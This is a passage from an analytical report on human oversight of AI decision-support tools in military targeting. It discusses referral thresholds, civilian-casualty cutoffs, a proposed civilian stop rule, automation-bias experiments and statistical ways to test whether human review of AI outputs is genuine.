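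The public descriptions also leave out what happens after a flag appears. If a commander can dismiss it with a click, the new function is a better warning that can still be bypassed, as the alerts reportedly were in February. The change is much more significant if the flag locks the target until an analyst resolves it. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a maximum age for target data or figures on how many mistakes the new functions catch.

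### Evidence that would show which rule works

The most informative document would be the school's target record, with its full history. Investigators could see when someone last judged the building's use, which dates the planners saw, whether the alert named this site, and who dismissed it. If the alert was one of hundreds, that would be a reason to prefer re-vetting to better warnings. If the reviews made the record look recent, there may have been no alert for it at all, and the first thing to fix would be how data age is measured.

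The Pentagon could use logs from the rest of the campaign to find out whether Minab was unusual. For each target struck, it could check whether a warning appeared, whether someone overrode it, and whether the site matched its description. It would have to include targets without warnings. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether old records were wrong more often than new ones, or how steeply the error rate rises with age.

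An exercise could then compare the three rules. Organisers would take 1,000 real records from a region at peace, choose 50 sites that have changed use since the last check, and assign planning teams at random to a warning, a block or compulsory re-vetting, all with the same deadline. They would count how many of the 50 each team approved, how many valid targets it failed to clear in time, and how many hours it spent. If teams using re-vetting caught 45 of the changed sites and teams using a block caught 40 in a fifth of the hours, a force short of analysts might reasonably choose the block for everything outside towns. That choice would not be reasonable if most officers under the block typed the same reason 1,000 times.

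## When a case must go to a higher authority

Sending a case to a higher authority helps only if that authority checks something that the people below did not. Seniority alone is not enough, since the commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts before the Minab strike were senior.

### How US forces grade the risk to civilians

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the most detailed public account of the American method. The Pentagon has since replaced it with a classified version, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list a casualty estimation worksheet among the materials for their course on the method.

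Analysts work through up to five levels. They first draw a hazard area around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon. If the area contains no civilian building or other protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves up a level and looks for a weapon or a method of attack with a smaller radius. At the first three levels, the radius is large enough that a person standing in the open beyond it has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level four, the bomb must explode inside the target or underground, and the standard becomes less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings.

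If a neighbouring house is still inside the hazard area, the analyst goes to level five and estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. Under the 2015 rules, the estimate is "5-High" when this number exceeds a preset limit, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The case then goes to a separate review for sensitive targets. A target can also be sensitive for other reasons, such as likely political consequences or blast effects across a border.

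The president or the defense secretary sets the cutoff for each operation. If neither does, the regional commander may set it. Whoever sets the cutoff can raise it with a new order, without changing the method.

A casualty threshold for referring strikes to a higher authority takes no account of people missing from the casualty estimate. The estimate leaves out passers-by and the effects of weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known.

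Casualty thresholds have a bigger gap when the target is misidentified, which is how most collateral damage incidents happen, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction. If planners believe a school is a naval building, they will probably not count anyone inside as a civilian. The casualty forecast can then be low, and the strike can stay below every threshold.

### The rise and fall of the American casualty cutoff

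Cutoffs began partly as a way to get strikes approved. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that on the first day of the Afghan war in 2001 a drone had found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Central Command later held a conference to agree on cutoffs in advance. With a cutoff of six, a commander who saw four possible civilians could go ahead without an argument.

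The limit on expected civilian casualties per strike was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. An officer who expected a strike to exceed the limit had to ask a higher authority, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or even the president.

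The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs in 2018, saying it had not found them "effective or useful". Gersten's experience suggests one reason. He sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and he says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The calls may still have been useful, because few officers will wake a general over a weak case, and Gersten may have asked only when his was strong. But if Austin was just trusting Gersten's judgment, the calls took time without catching any mistakes.

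Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told the paper there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to fewer civilian deaths. David Deptula, the retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, and that the delay gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, because a strict limit might save people near targets while leaving others under enemy rule for longer.

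A government can also loosen a threshold by letting more junior people decide. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed senior officers to strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to Military Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the change by sharing a CBS News report with the word "Correct". In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that more than a dozen current and former national security staff said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* (2026) reports that Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" during the Iran war, then emphasised precautions more as facts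 about the school emerged. The public does not know which numerical limits, if any, applied in that campaign.

### Israel's limits in Gaza

The Israeli military has four levels of risk for a strike, which allow no civilian deaths or up to five, ten or 20. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more.

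At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, the Israeli military leadership set 20 as the standard number of civilian lives that mid-ranking officers could risk to hit even the lowest-ranking fighters. They needed a senior commander's authorisation only when a target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or a health facility, and senior commanders regularly gave it. On a few occasions, senior generals or political leaders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Airwars estimated that one of these strikes, which killed the commander Ibrahim Biari, also killed at least 125 other people.

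An order of 8 October added a daily limit of 500 civilians endangered by all strikes combined. The military would reach that limit after 25 strikes if each carried the maximum risk of 20. Ynet also reports that Israeli sources called the limit a precaution, while the legal scholar Michael Schmitt warned that officers could read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later. Officers could then, in principle, approve 100 strikes in a day with 19 expected deaths each, or 1,900 in total, without referring any of them to a higher authority.

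These limits depended on a rough estimate. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to judge how many people had left. Officers usually assumed that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as those in the sector as a whole. But families crowd together in wartime, so a house could hold far more people than before the war while the estimate showed fewer. The data also went out of date quickly. In November 2023, Israel struck a building seven hours after last checking the target's location. The target had already left, and the strike killed two women.

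From November 2023 the military tightened some rules, and halved the number of civilians it would endanger to hit low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. The military acknowledged to the Times that the rules had changed after 7 October, but said its methods consistently "adhere to the rules of law". It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnel network and fighters who hide among civilians. A senior officer said the leadership had believed that Israel faced an existential threat. In its response, the military did not answer questions about the population model.

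The law of war sets no maximum number of deaths, so a limit of 20 is not unlawful in itself. The law requires that the harm not be excessive for the particular target. Twenty expected deaths are much harder to justify when the target is a lookout than when it is a commander about to launch an attack. If the same limit applies to both, a hurried officer can easily skip weighing the harm against the importance of the target.

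### What could trigger a referral

Casualty limits are based on expected harm and do little to show whether the target is correctly described in its file. A decision-support system can also check for signs of error. Wei and Shu want the state, not the supplier, to control the thresholds for these checks, because a supplier's update can change a model's errors even when it improves the model in other ways.

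Six triggers are plausible for a case like the walled compound, and each has a blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | The software gives a 60 per cent chance that the shapes are vehicles | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| Conflicting sources | An intercept suggests a depot, but a recent image shows washing lines | Two reports that agree because both repeat the same false claim |
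| Old data | Nobody has checked the building's use for three years | A recent edit that makes an old judgment look new |
| Protected site nearby | A clinic stands across the road | A clinic that nobody has recorded |
| High expected harm | The forecast is 12 civilian deaths | People missing from the forecast |
| Unfamiliar setting | The model learned from desert images and the compound is in snow | A change that nobody recognises as important |

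A protected site or a high forecast makes a mistake more serious, while the other four make a mistake more likely. A force needs to consider the severity and likelihood of a mistake together.

High expected harm is also a reason to refer a case, even when nobody doubts the facts. If a strike will certainly kill 12 civilians, someone with enough authority should decide whether the target justifies those deaths, and answer for that decision.

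### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a higher review for errors is worthwhile depends on *p*, the chance that the recommendation is wrong; *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that the review catches; *L*, the loss if an error leads to a strike; and *c*, the cost of the review, measured in the same units as *L*.

Without a referral, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the force pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewers miss, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Referral is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

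*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the chance of error above which a case should go up: *c* / (*dL*).

In an invented example, a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a review counts as a loss of 5, and reviewers catch half of all errors. The threshold for referral is then 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1 per cent. If a recommendation has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, referring it prevents a loss of 15 units on average, which is more than the 5 lost to the review. At half a per cent, it prevents a loss of only 2.5, so the review isn't worthwhile.

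The quality of the review matters as much as the stakes. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. If the reviewer approves everything, *d* is zero and no case is worth referring for this purpose, however dangerous. Improving the review may therefore do more good than referring more cases. An analyst with a new satellite image might catch nine errors in ten, which would lower the threshold to about 0.6 per cent at the same cost.

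The expected loss from a review includes any loss caused by the delay. Suppose the target is a missile launcher, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will leave during the review, and its escape would mean a loss of 300 units. The total expected loss is then 5 + 0.2 × 300, or 65 units, and the threshold rises to 13 per cent. If the target is a bunker that will still be there next week, the delay adds almost nothing to the total.

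A force that reviews some targets more carefully than others is already weighing lives against staff time, usually without saying so. Many people will still object to putting a value on lives, and nobody can measure *L* precisely. A force should use the formula only to decide which cases get an extra review. Commanders must still do everything feasible to verify a target, as the law requires, and must not strike one whose identity remains in doubt.

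### Why a confidence score is not enough

The software's confidence score is not a reliable source for *p*, the chance of error. The score usually measures how well the inputs support an answer, and the inputs may be false. A model can therefore show 99 per cent confidence when the chance of error is higher than 1 per cent.

Suppose a database lists a building as a naval store, and an image shows a building of the right shape in the right place. An AI model is 99 per cent confident that this is the listed building. In the model of data age described earlier, about 13 per cent of records for ordinary buildings were wrong after seven years. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the building is a naval store is about 0.99 × 0.87, or 86 per cent. An officer who relied on the AI model's score would put the chance of error at 1 per cent instead of about 14 per cent, and would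 see little reason for a review.

Scores can mislead even when the data is correct. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 90 per cent of the outputs it scores at 90 per cent should be correct. Testers can check this by grouping past outputs by score and measuring what share of each group was correct. If a model scored 1,000 targets at 99 per cent and 50 were wrong, its error rate at that score is 5 per cent, five times the threshold in the worked case.

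Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident, and that a simple adjustment to their confidence scores largely corrected this on data like the test data. But Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration gets worse as new data differs more from the training data. Such differences are common in war, and a score adjusted on clear summer images may mean little in snow, which caused problems for Maven.

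Another approach is to train the model to decide when to hand a case to a person. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues described a method called learning to defer, which takes account of the person's errors as well as the model's. The model should pass on a case when the person is likely to do better, even if its own confidence is fairly high, and keep the rest. This is close to including *d* in the formula. Training requires many past cases that record both the person's decision and the truth, and armed forces have few of those. If the reviewers in the training records approved nearly everything, the model could learn that referral achieves nothing and stop referring cases.

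A low confidence score is a good reason to look at a case again, but a high score should not cancel a referral that another trigger has caused.

### Allies with different thresholds

Allies may disagree about when a case needs review. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Sicily acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. Members can also have their own doctrine on civilian harm, such as *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE.

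Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software makes a recommendation, while the other waits for human review. The mismatch delays the strike, duplicates surveillance and wastes fuel, and over time the allies may stop trusting each other.

A coalition could also end up following its loosest rule. If one ally needs a general's approval to risk five civilian lives and another lets a major risk ten, planners in a hurry have a reason to give the target to the second ally. Nobody breaks a rule, but the stricter country's intelligence leads to a strike that its own forces could not have carried out without a general's approval. The stricter country could prevent this by sharing the intelligence only on condition that its own threshold applies.

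Kreps suggests three standard confidence bands. In her example, a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would need human review, and a low one would require more intelligence. Common bands would make allies more predictable, but the top band has the weakness described above, because a false record can produce a confident identification. The same confidence score can also mean different things in different systems. If one ally's model is right 97 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, and another's is right 80 per cent of the time, a shared threshold of 90 per cent gives them very different error rates.

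Her proposal for joint exercises is more useful. Organisers would give several units identical inputs, compare the units' responses, and change training or doctrine where they differ. Allies would not need to buy the same model for this. Wei and Shu argue that compatible formats for data origins, logs and human authorisation are enough.

### Too many referrals

Triggers that may seem reasonable individually can together refer more cases than senior officers can handle. Suppose each of the six triggers applies to 5 per cent of targets, independently of the others. The chance that a target sets off at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, roughly 340 targets a day, that would mean about 90 referrals a day. If each takes a senior officer 20 minutes, the daily referrals would require about 30 hours of work.

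Sending more referrals can reduce protection, because officers with a full queue will read faster and catch fewer errors. If they catch one error in ten instead of one in two, the threshold in the worked case should rise from 1 to 5 per cent, and many of the referrals now in the queue would no longer be worth sending.

Most cases don't need to go to a senior commander. A question about what a building is should go to an imagery analyst who is new to the case and is likely to answer it better than a commander. The commander's time is best kept for cases where the facts are clear and the expected harm is high. A force can also combine the triggers into one estimate of risk, so that a slightly old record counts for less in an empty desert than in a town.

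If the queue is still too long, commanders could approve fewer targets that day, starting with the most urgent, rather than loosen the threshold. A threshold that loosens whenever the force gets busy is weakest at the start of a war, when the number of targets peaks and staff have had the least time to check them.

### The civilian stop rule

A referral concerns one target at a time, so it may not reveal that the same fault is affecting hundreds of others. Brian Hudson proposes a remedy in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus. He wants Congress to require that credible evidence of grave civilian harm trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role.

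Hudson takes the idea from software engineering, where teams agree in advance on an "error budget". If a service fails more often than the budget allows, they stop releasing new features until they have found and fixed the problem. He notes that the Red Cross recommends re-testing or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. He considers the House's plan to extend Pentagon policy to decision support a start, but says it would not pause anything automatically.

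The proposal leaves its main terms open. If killing ten civilians in a strike counted as grave harm, and one strike in 1,000 killed that many, the Iran campaign would have triggered the rule about every three days. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a broad reading of "comparable missions" could have stopped most of the campaign. Hudson's rule could take effect after a single failure, unlike an error budget in software, which allows a set number.

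Pausing the software could put civilians at greater risk, because planners might fall back on the same old database without the tools that flag a mismatch. After Minab, it would have made more sense to suspend strikes on all fixed buildings whose use nobody had recently confirmed, whether or not Maven had recommended them as targets. The stop rule would work better if it could also suspend a data source or a category of target.

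An enemy might also try to trigger the rule by faking evidence of a massacre or moving civilians next to likely targets. Requiring credible evidence reduces the risk from fakes, but checking it takes time, and a faulty system would stay in use meanwhile. One compromise is to pause the narrowest relevant category automatically for perhaps 48 hours and let an independent reviewer extend the pause. Defences against incoming missiles should be exempt, since switching them off would leave troops and civilians exposed.

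Commanders would have a reason to avoid finding civilian deaths if each discovery could mean losing a useful tool. The review therefore has to be independent, and the Pentagon is poorly equipped for that. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Two defense officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the department had carried out its 2022 plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, the evaluation found that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law.

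These objections are reasons to narrow the rule rather than abandon it. After Minab, suspending strikes on unverified buildings for even two days would have forced someone to ask how many other entries had the same fault.

### How to tell whether a threshold is set well

The most basic test is to compare forecasts with what happened. If strikes with a forecast of two civilian deaths kill six on average, a limit of five forecast deaths is in effect a limit of about 15 actual deaths. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer, told Defense Daily that the military never checks its forecasts against actual deaths, partly because it stopped investigating on the ground. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of a single estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said the differences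 between predicted and actual harm made such statistics necessary. The comparison has since become harder because, Turse reports, the protection center has also scrapped its database of civilian harm.

A force also needs to check the cases it did not refer. It could send a random sample of them, say one in 50, for the same full review. If reviewers find a serious error in 3 per cent of that sample, a threshold meant to refer any case with a risk of serious error above 1 per cent is not working. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, reviewers would need to check about 300 sampled cases and find no errors.

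The cases just above the threshold give the best evidence of whether it is set correctly. In the worked example, such a case has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and reviewers catch half of all errors, so they should reject about one in 200. If they reject one in 20, the threshold is probably too high, and many similar errors are getting through just below it. If they reject none in 1,000, either the cases are sounder than expected or the reviewers are missing errors, and testing the reviewers with seeded errors can show which.

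Analysts should also look for forecasts that bunch at or just below a limit. If the cutoff is 20 and the records show 90 strikes with a forecast of 19 or 20 but only four with 21 or 22, staff may be adjusting their estimates to avoid a referral. Some of the bunching could be innocent, since planners are supposed to look for a smaller bomb when the first estimate is too high. Analysts could tell the difference from the logs, which would show whether a planner lowered the forecast by changing the weapon, the fuze or the aim point, or only by reducing the estimated number of people in the house.

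## How to measure whether human review is real

Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* discusses the risk of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person to satisfy a policy or take the blame, but that person has too little time, understanding or power to change the outcome. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Israel's use of Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza.

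### Twenty seconds in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, reported that the system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. One unnamed source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), they used that time to make sure the target was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen the target. Common Dreams relays a quotation in which a source identified as B., possibly the same person, spoke of "just a few seconds".

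A check on the target's sex catches very few kinds of mistake. According to Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit sampled its outputs and found about 90 per cent of them accurate. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked would be wrongly marked. If five of those 100 were women, officers who checked only the target's sex would catch those five mistakes and approve the other 95. The sampling tested the model but not how well the officers reviewed its outputs.

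The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the claims in a response to the *Guardian*. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Such directives could exist without officers following them, and Abraham's sources were describing what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and says it remains unclear whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets after the machine's initial assessment.

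Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the 20-second account "likely incorrect" in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. But commanders could have both accepted low confidence levels and allowed quick reviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. Review logs would help most, especially if they showed how many people officers took off the list. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, careful officers should have removed roughly that share.

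### What the experiments measured

In the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adult members of the public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to aircraft features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the image hidden.

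Participants gave their own answer first. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of change was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with some background, the highest of any group, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. A one-hour introduction to AI might therefore make military analysts trust it more without making them better at spotting mistakes.

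However, changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. They were also better at resisting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

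Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did.

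The paper also reports a doubtful figure that would suggest a lot of distrust, which is that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. About 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets should have received it in about 520 of their 1,180 easier rounds. The analysis counts 516 trials, nearly all of them, although the paper says it kept only those in which the advice contradicted the first answer. The total therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets were already right and were counted as rejecting the advice only because they had nothing to change.

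Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. The advice was wrong about half the time, so an alert participant would soon have learned to doubt it. An officer whose software is right 99 times in 100 gets much less practice at doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on similar research to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic for an officer using reliable software near the end of a long shift.

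The experiments also could not detect omissions, such as a reviewer who fails to notice a clinic because the software didn't flag it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied members of the US military, but his experiment examined what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Officers who express healthy scepticism on a questionnaire can still approve a bad target at the end of a shift.

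### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence provides evidence from real operations involving trained crews and fatal mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET brief, compares the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify threats and fire without human input while a person stands ready to stop them. The two services used these similar systems very differently.

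Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said crew training favoured rote drills over judgment. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had introduced measures to put humans firmly in control before Patriot shot down the F-18. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

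The crews also faced a hard statistical problem because missile attacks were far rarer than aircraft sorties. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose the system detected every missile and mistook only one sortie in 1,000 for a threat. It would then raise nine correct alarms and 41 false ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong 82 per cent of the time.

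The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying aircraft. Several sailors took part in each identification, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

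A force can't measure the depth of human review by counting how often people overrule the software, because overruling it was the fatal mistake on the *Vincennes*. The Navy's manual shows that distrust of a machine doesn't necessarily make people cautious about firing. It told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and received no correct identification signal.

The comparison explains how training and doctrine can shape trust, but it rests on a few accidents in different conditions, and nobody measured what share of errors each service's crews caught. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation, attributing such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. In one Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority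 because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. If Ding is right, better displays and closer contact between crews and developers may prevent more deaths than telling crews to be sceptical.

### Five measures and their weaknesses

A targeting cell could collect five measures of review depth, most of them from its ordinary logs.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | How staff could game it |
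|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for the required checks | An expert may be quick and right | Leave the file open |
| Share of outputs rejected | Someone who approves everything from a faulty model | A good model and an idle reviewer both produce a low rate | Reject a few cases at random |
| Independent sources opened | Whether the reviewer had the evidence on screen | Two reports may repeat one false claim | Click without reading |
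| Agreement between two separate reviewers | Cases that need a third opinion | Both may trust the same wrong label | Confer before answering |
| Share of seeded errors caught | How many known mistakes a reviewer notices | Planted mistakes may be easier than real ones | Learn to recognise them, or reject everything |

Review time is most useful for detecting reviews that were too short. If the rules require an officer to compare two images and read a report, approval within 20 seconds proves that the officer skipped something. Taking ten minutes proves very little about how carefully the officer reviewed the material, and if commanders set a minimum time, tired staff will wait for the clock to run out. Counting the sources opened has a similar limit, because an officer can open a source without reading it carefully. The same problem applies to the proposed rule requiring a source other than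 AI.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to misread. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

rejection rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects 1 per cent of its targets. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches only one error in ten and rejects nothing correct also has a 1 per cent rejection rate, but lets through 90 wrong targets out of 1,000. To tell the two cases apart, the force needs an independent estimate of the model's error rate, for example from a slow, thorough audit of a random sample.

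Agreement between reviewers can be just as deceptive. Two officers who each approve 99 per cent of cases without opening a file will agree about 98 per cent of the time by pure chance. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is about zero for these two officers, which would show that their review is not real. But kappa would miss errors shared by two diligent officers who both believed the same outdated database.

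A force can also use two separate reviews to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a batch and reviewer B finds 16, including eight of A's 20. This suggests that B catches about 40 per cent of all errors, so the batch contains about 16 / 0.4, or 40. Together the reviewers found 28, so about 12 remain. The method doesn't require planting errors in the batch, but it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, more than 12 remain.

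### What a seeded-error score proves

Seeded errors test human review more directly than the other four measures, because the organisers know which cases are wrong. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is also an estimate of *d*, the share of all errors a review catches, which is needed for the earlier referral formula.

Small tests give uncertain answers. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, they score 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent. Their true miss rate could be one error in five or one in 30. If they catch nine of ten, the interval runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. If they catch 450 of 500, it narrows to about 87 to 92 per cent.

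Showing that mistakes are very rare takes even more cases. As with the sample of unreferred cases, 95 per cent confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent of errors requires about 300 seeded errors with none missed. Reviewers whose true miss rate is 1 per cent have a 0.99^*n* chance of catching all *n* errors, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299. If they miss one, the test needs 473 seeded errors.

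A cell of 20 people could share the work, with 15 seeded errors each. The total would measure how well the cell catches errors but not how well each member does, because someone who misses one error in 20 still has a 46 per cent chance of a perfect score on 15. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, so using the same mislabelled warehouse 300 times would test only whether people recognise that warehouse.

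Organisers also have to count the valid targets that reviewers wrongly reject, since anyone can catch every seeded error by rejecting everything. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called *d′* (a different quantity from *d*):

*d′* = z(share of errors rejected) − z(share of valid targets rejected),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who rejects 90 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the valid targets scores about 2.9. One who rejects 90 per cent of the errors and 60 per cent of the valid targets scores about 1.0, because that reviewer is mostly just saying no.

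Some military AI outputs can't be checked against a known correct answer. Pfaff distinguishes puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, from mysteries, such as predicting what an enemy commander will do. Even a plan that fails may have been the best one available. Testers can plant a factual mistake in a plan, such as a bridge that no longer exists or a flight longer than the aircraft's range, but they can't plant a prediction they know to be wrong. A good score on planted errors would therefore be much better evidence that people can review target identification than that they can review strategy.

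### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have used this method for decades under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer should flag it, and the system then reveals that the threat was fictional. Airports use officers' scores to monitor staff, and the fictional threats keep officers alert to objects they might otherwise almost never see.

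People miss things much more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers who searched images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A targeting exercise in which a fifth of the cases are wrong could therefore make reviewers look much better at catching errors than they are on an ordinary day, when errors are rarer.

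The planted threats also have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) notes that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the method. Officers could learn to recognize signs of editing rather than the threats themselves. The US aviation regulator planned a test for this problem in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real threat items with those on fictional ones.

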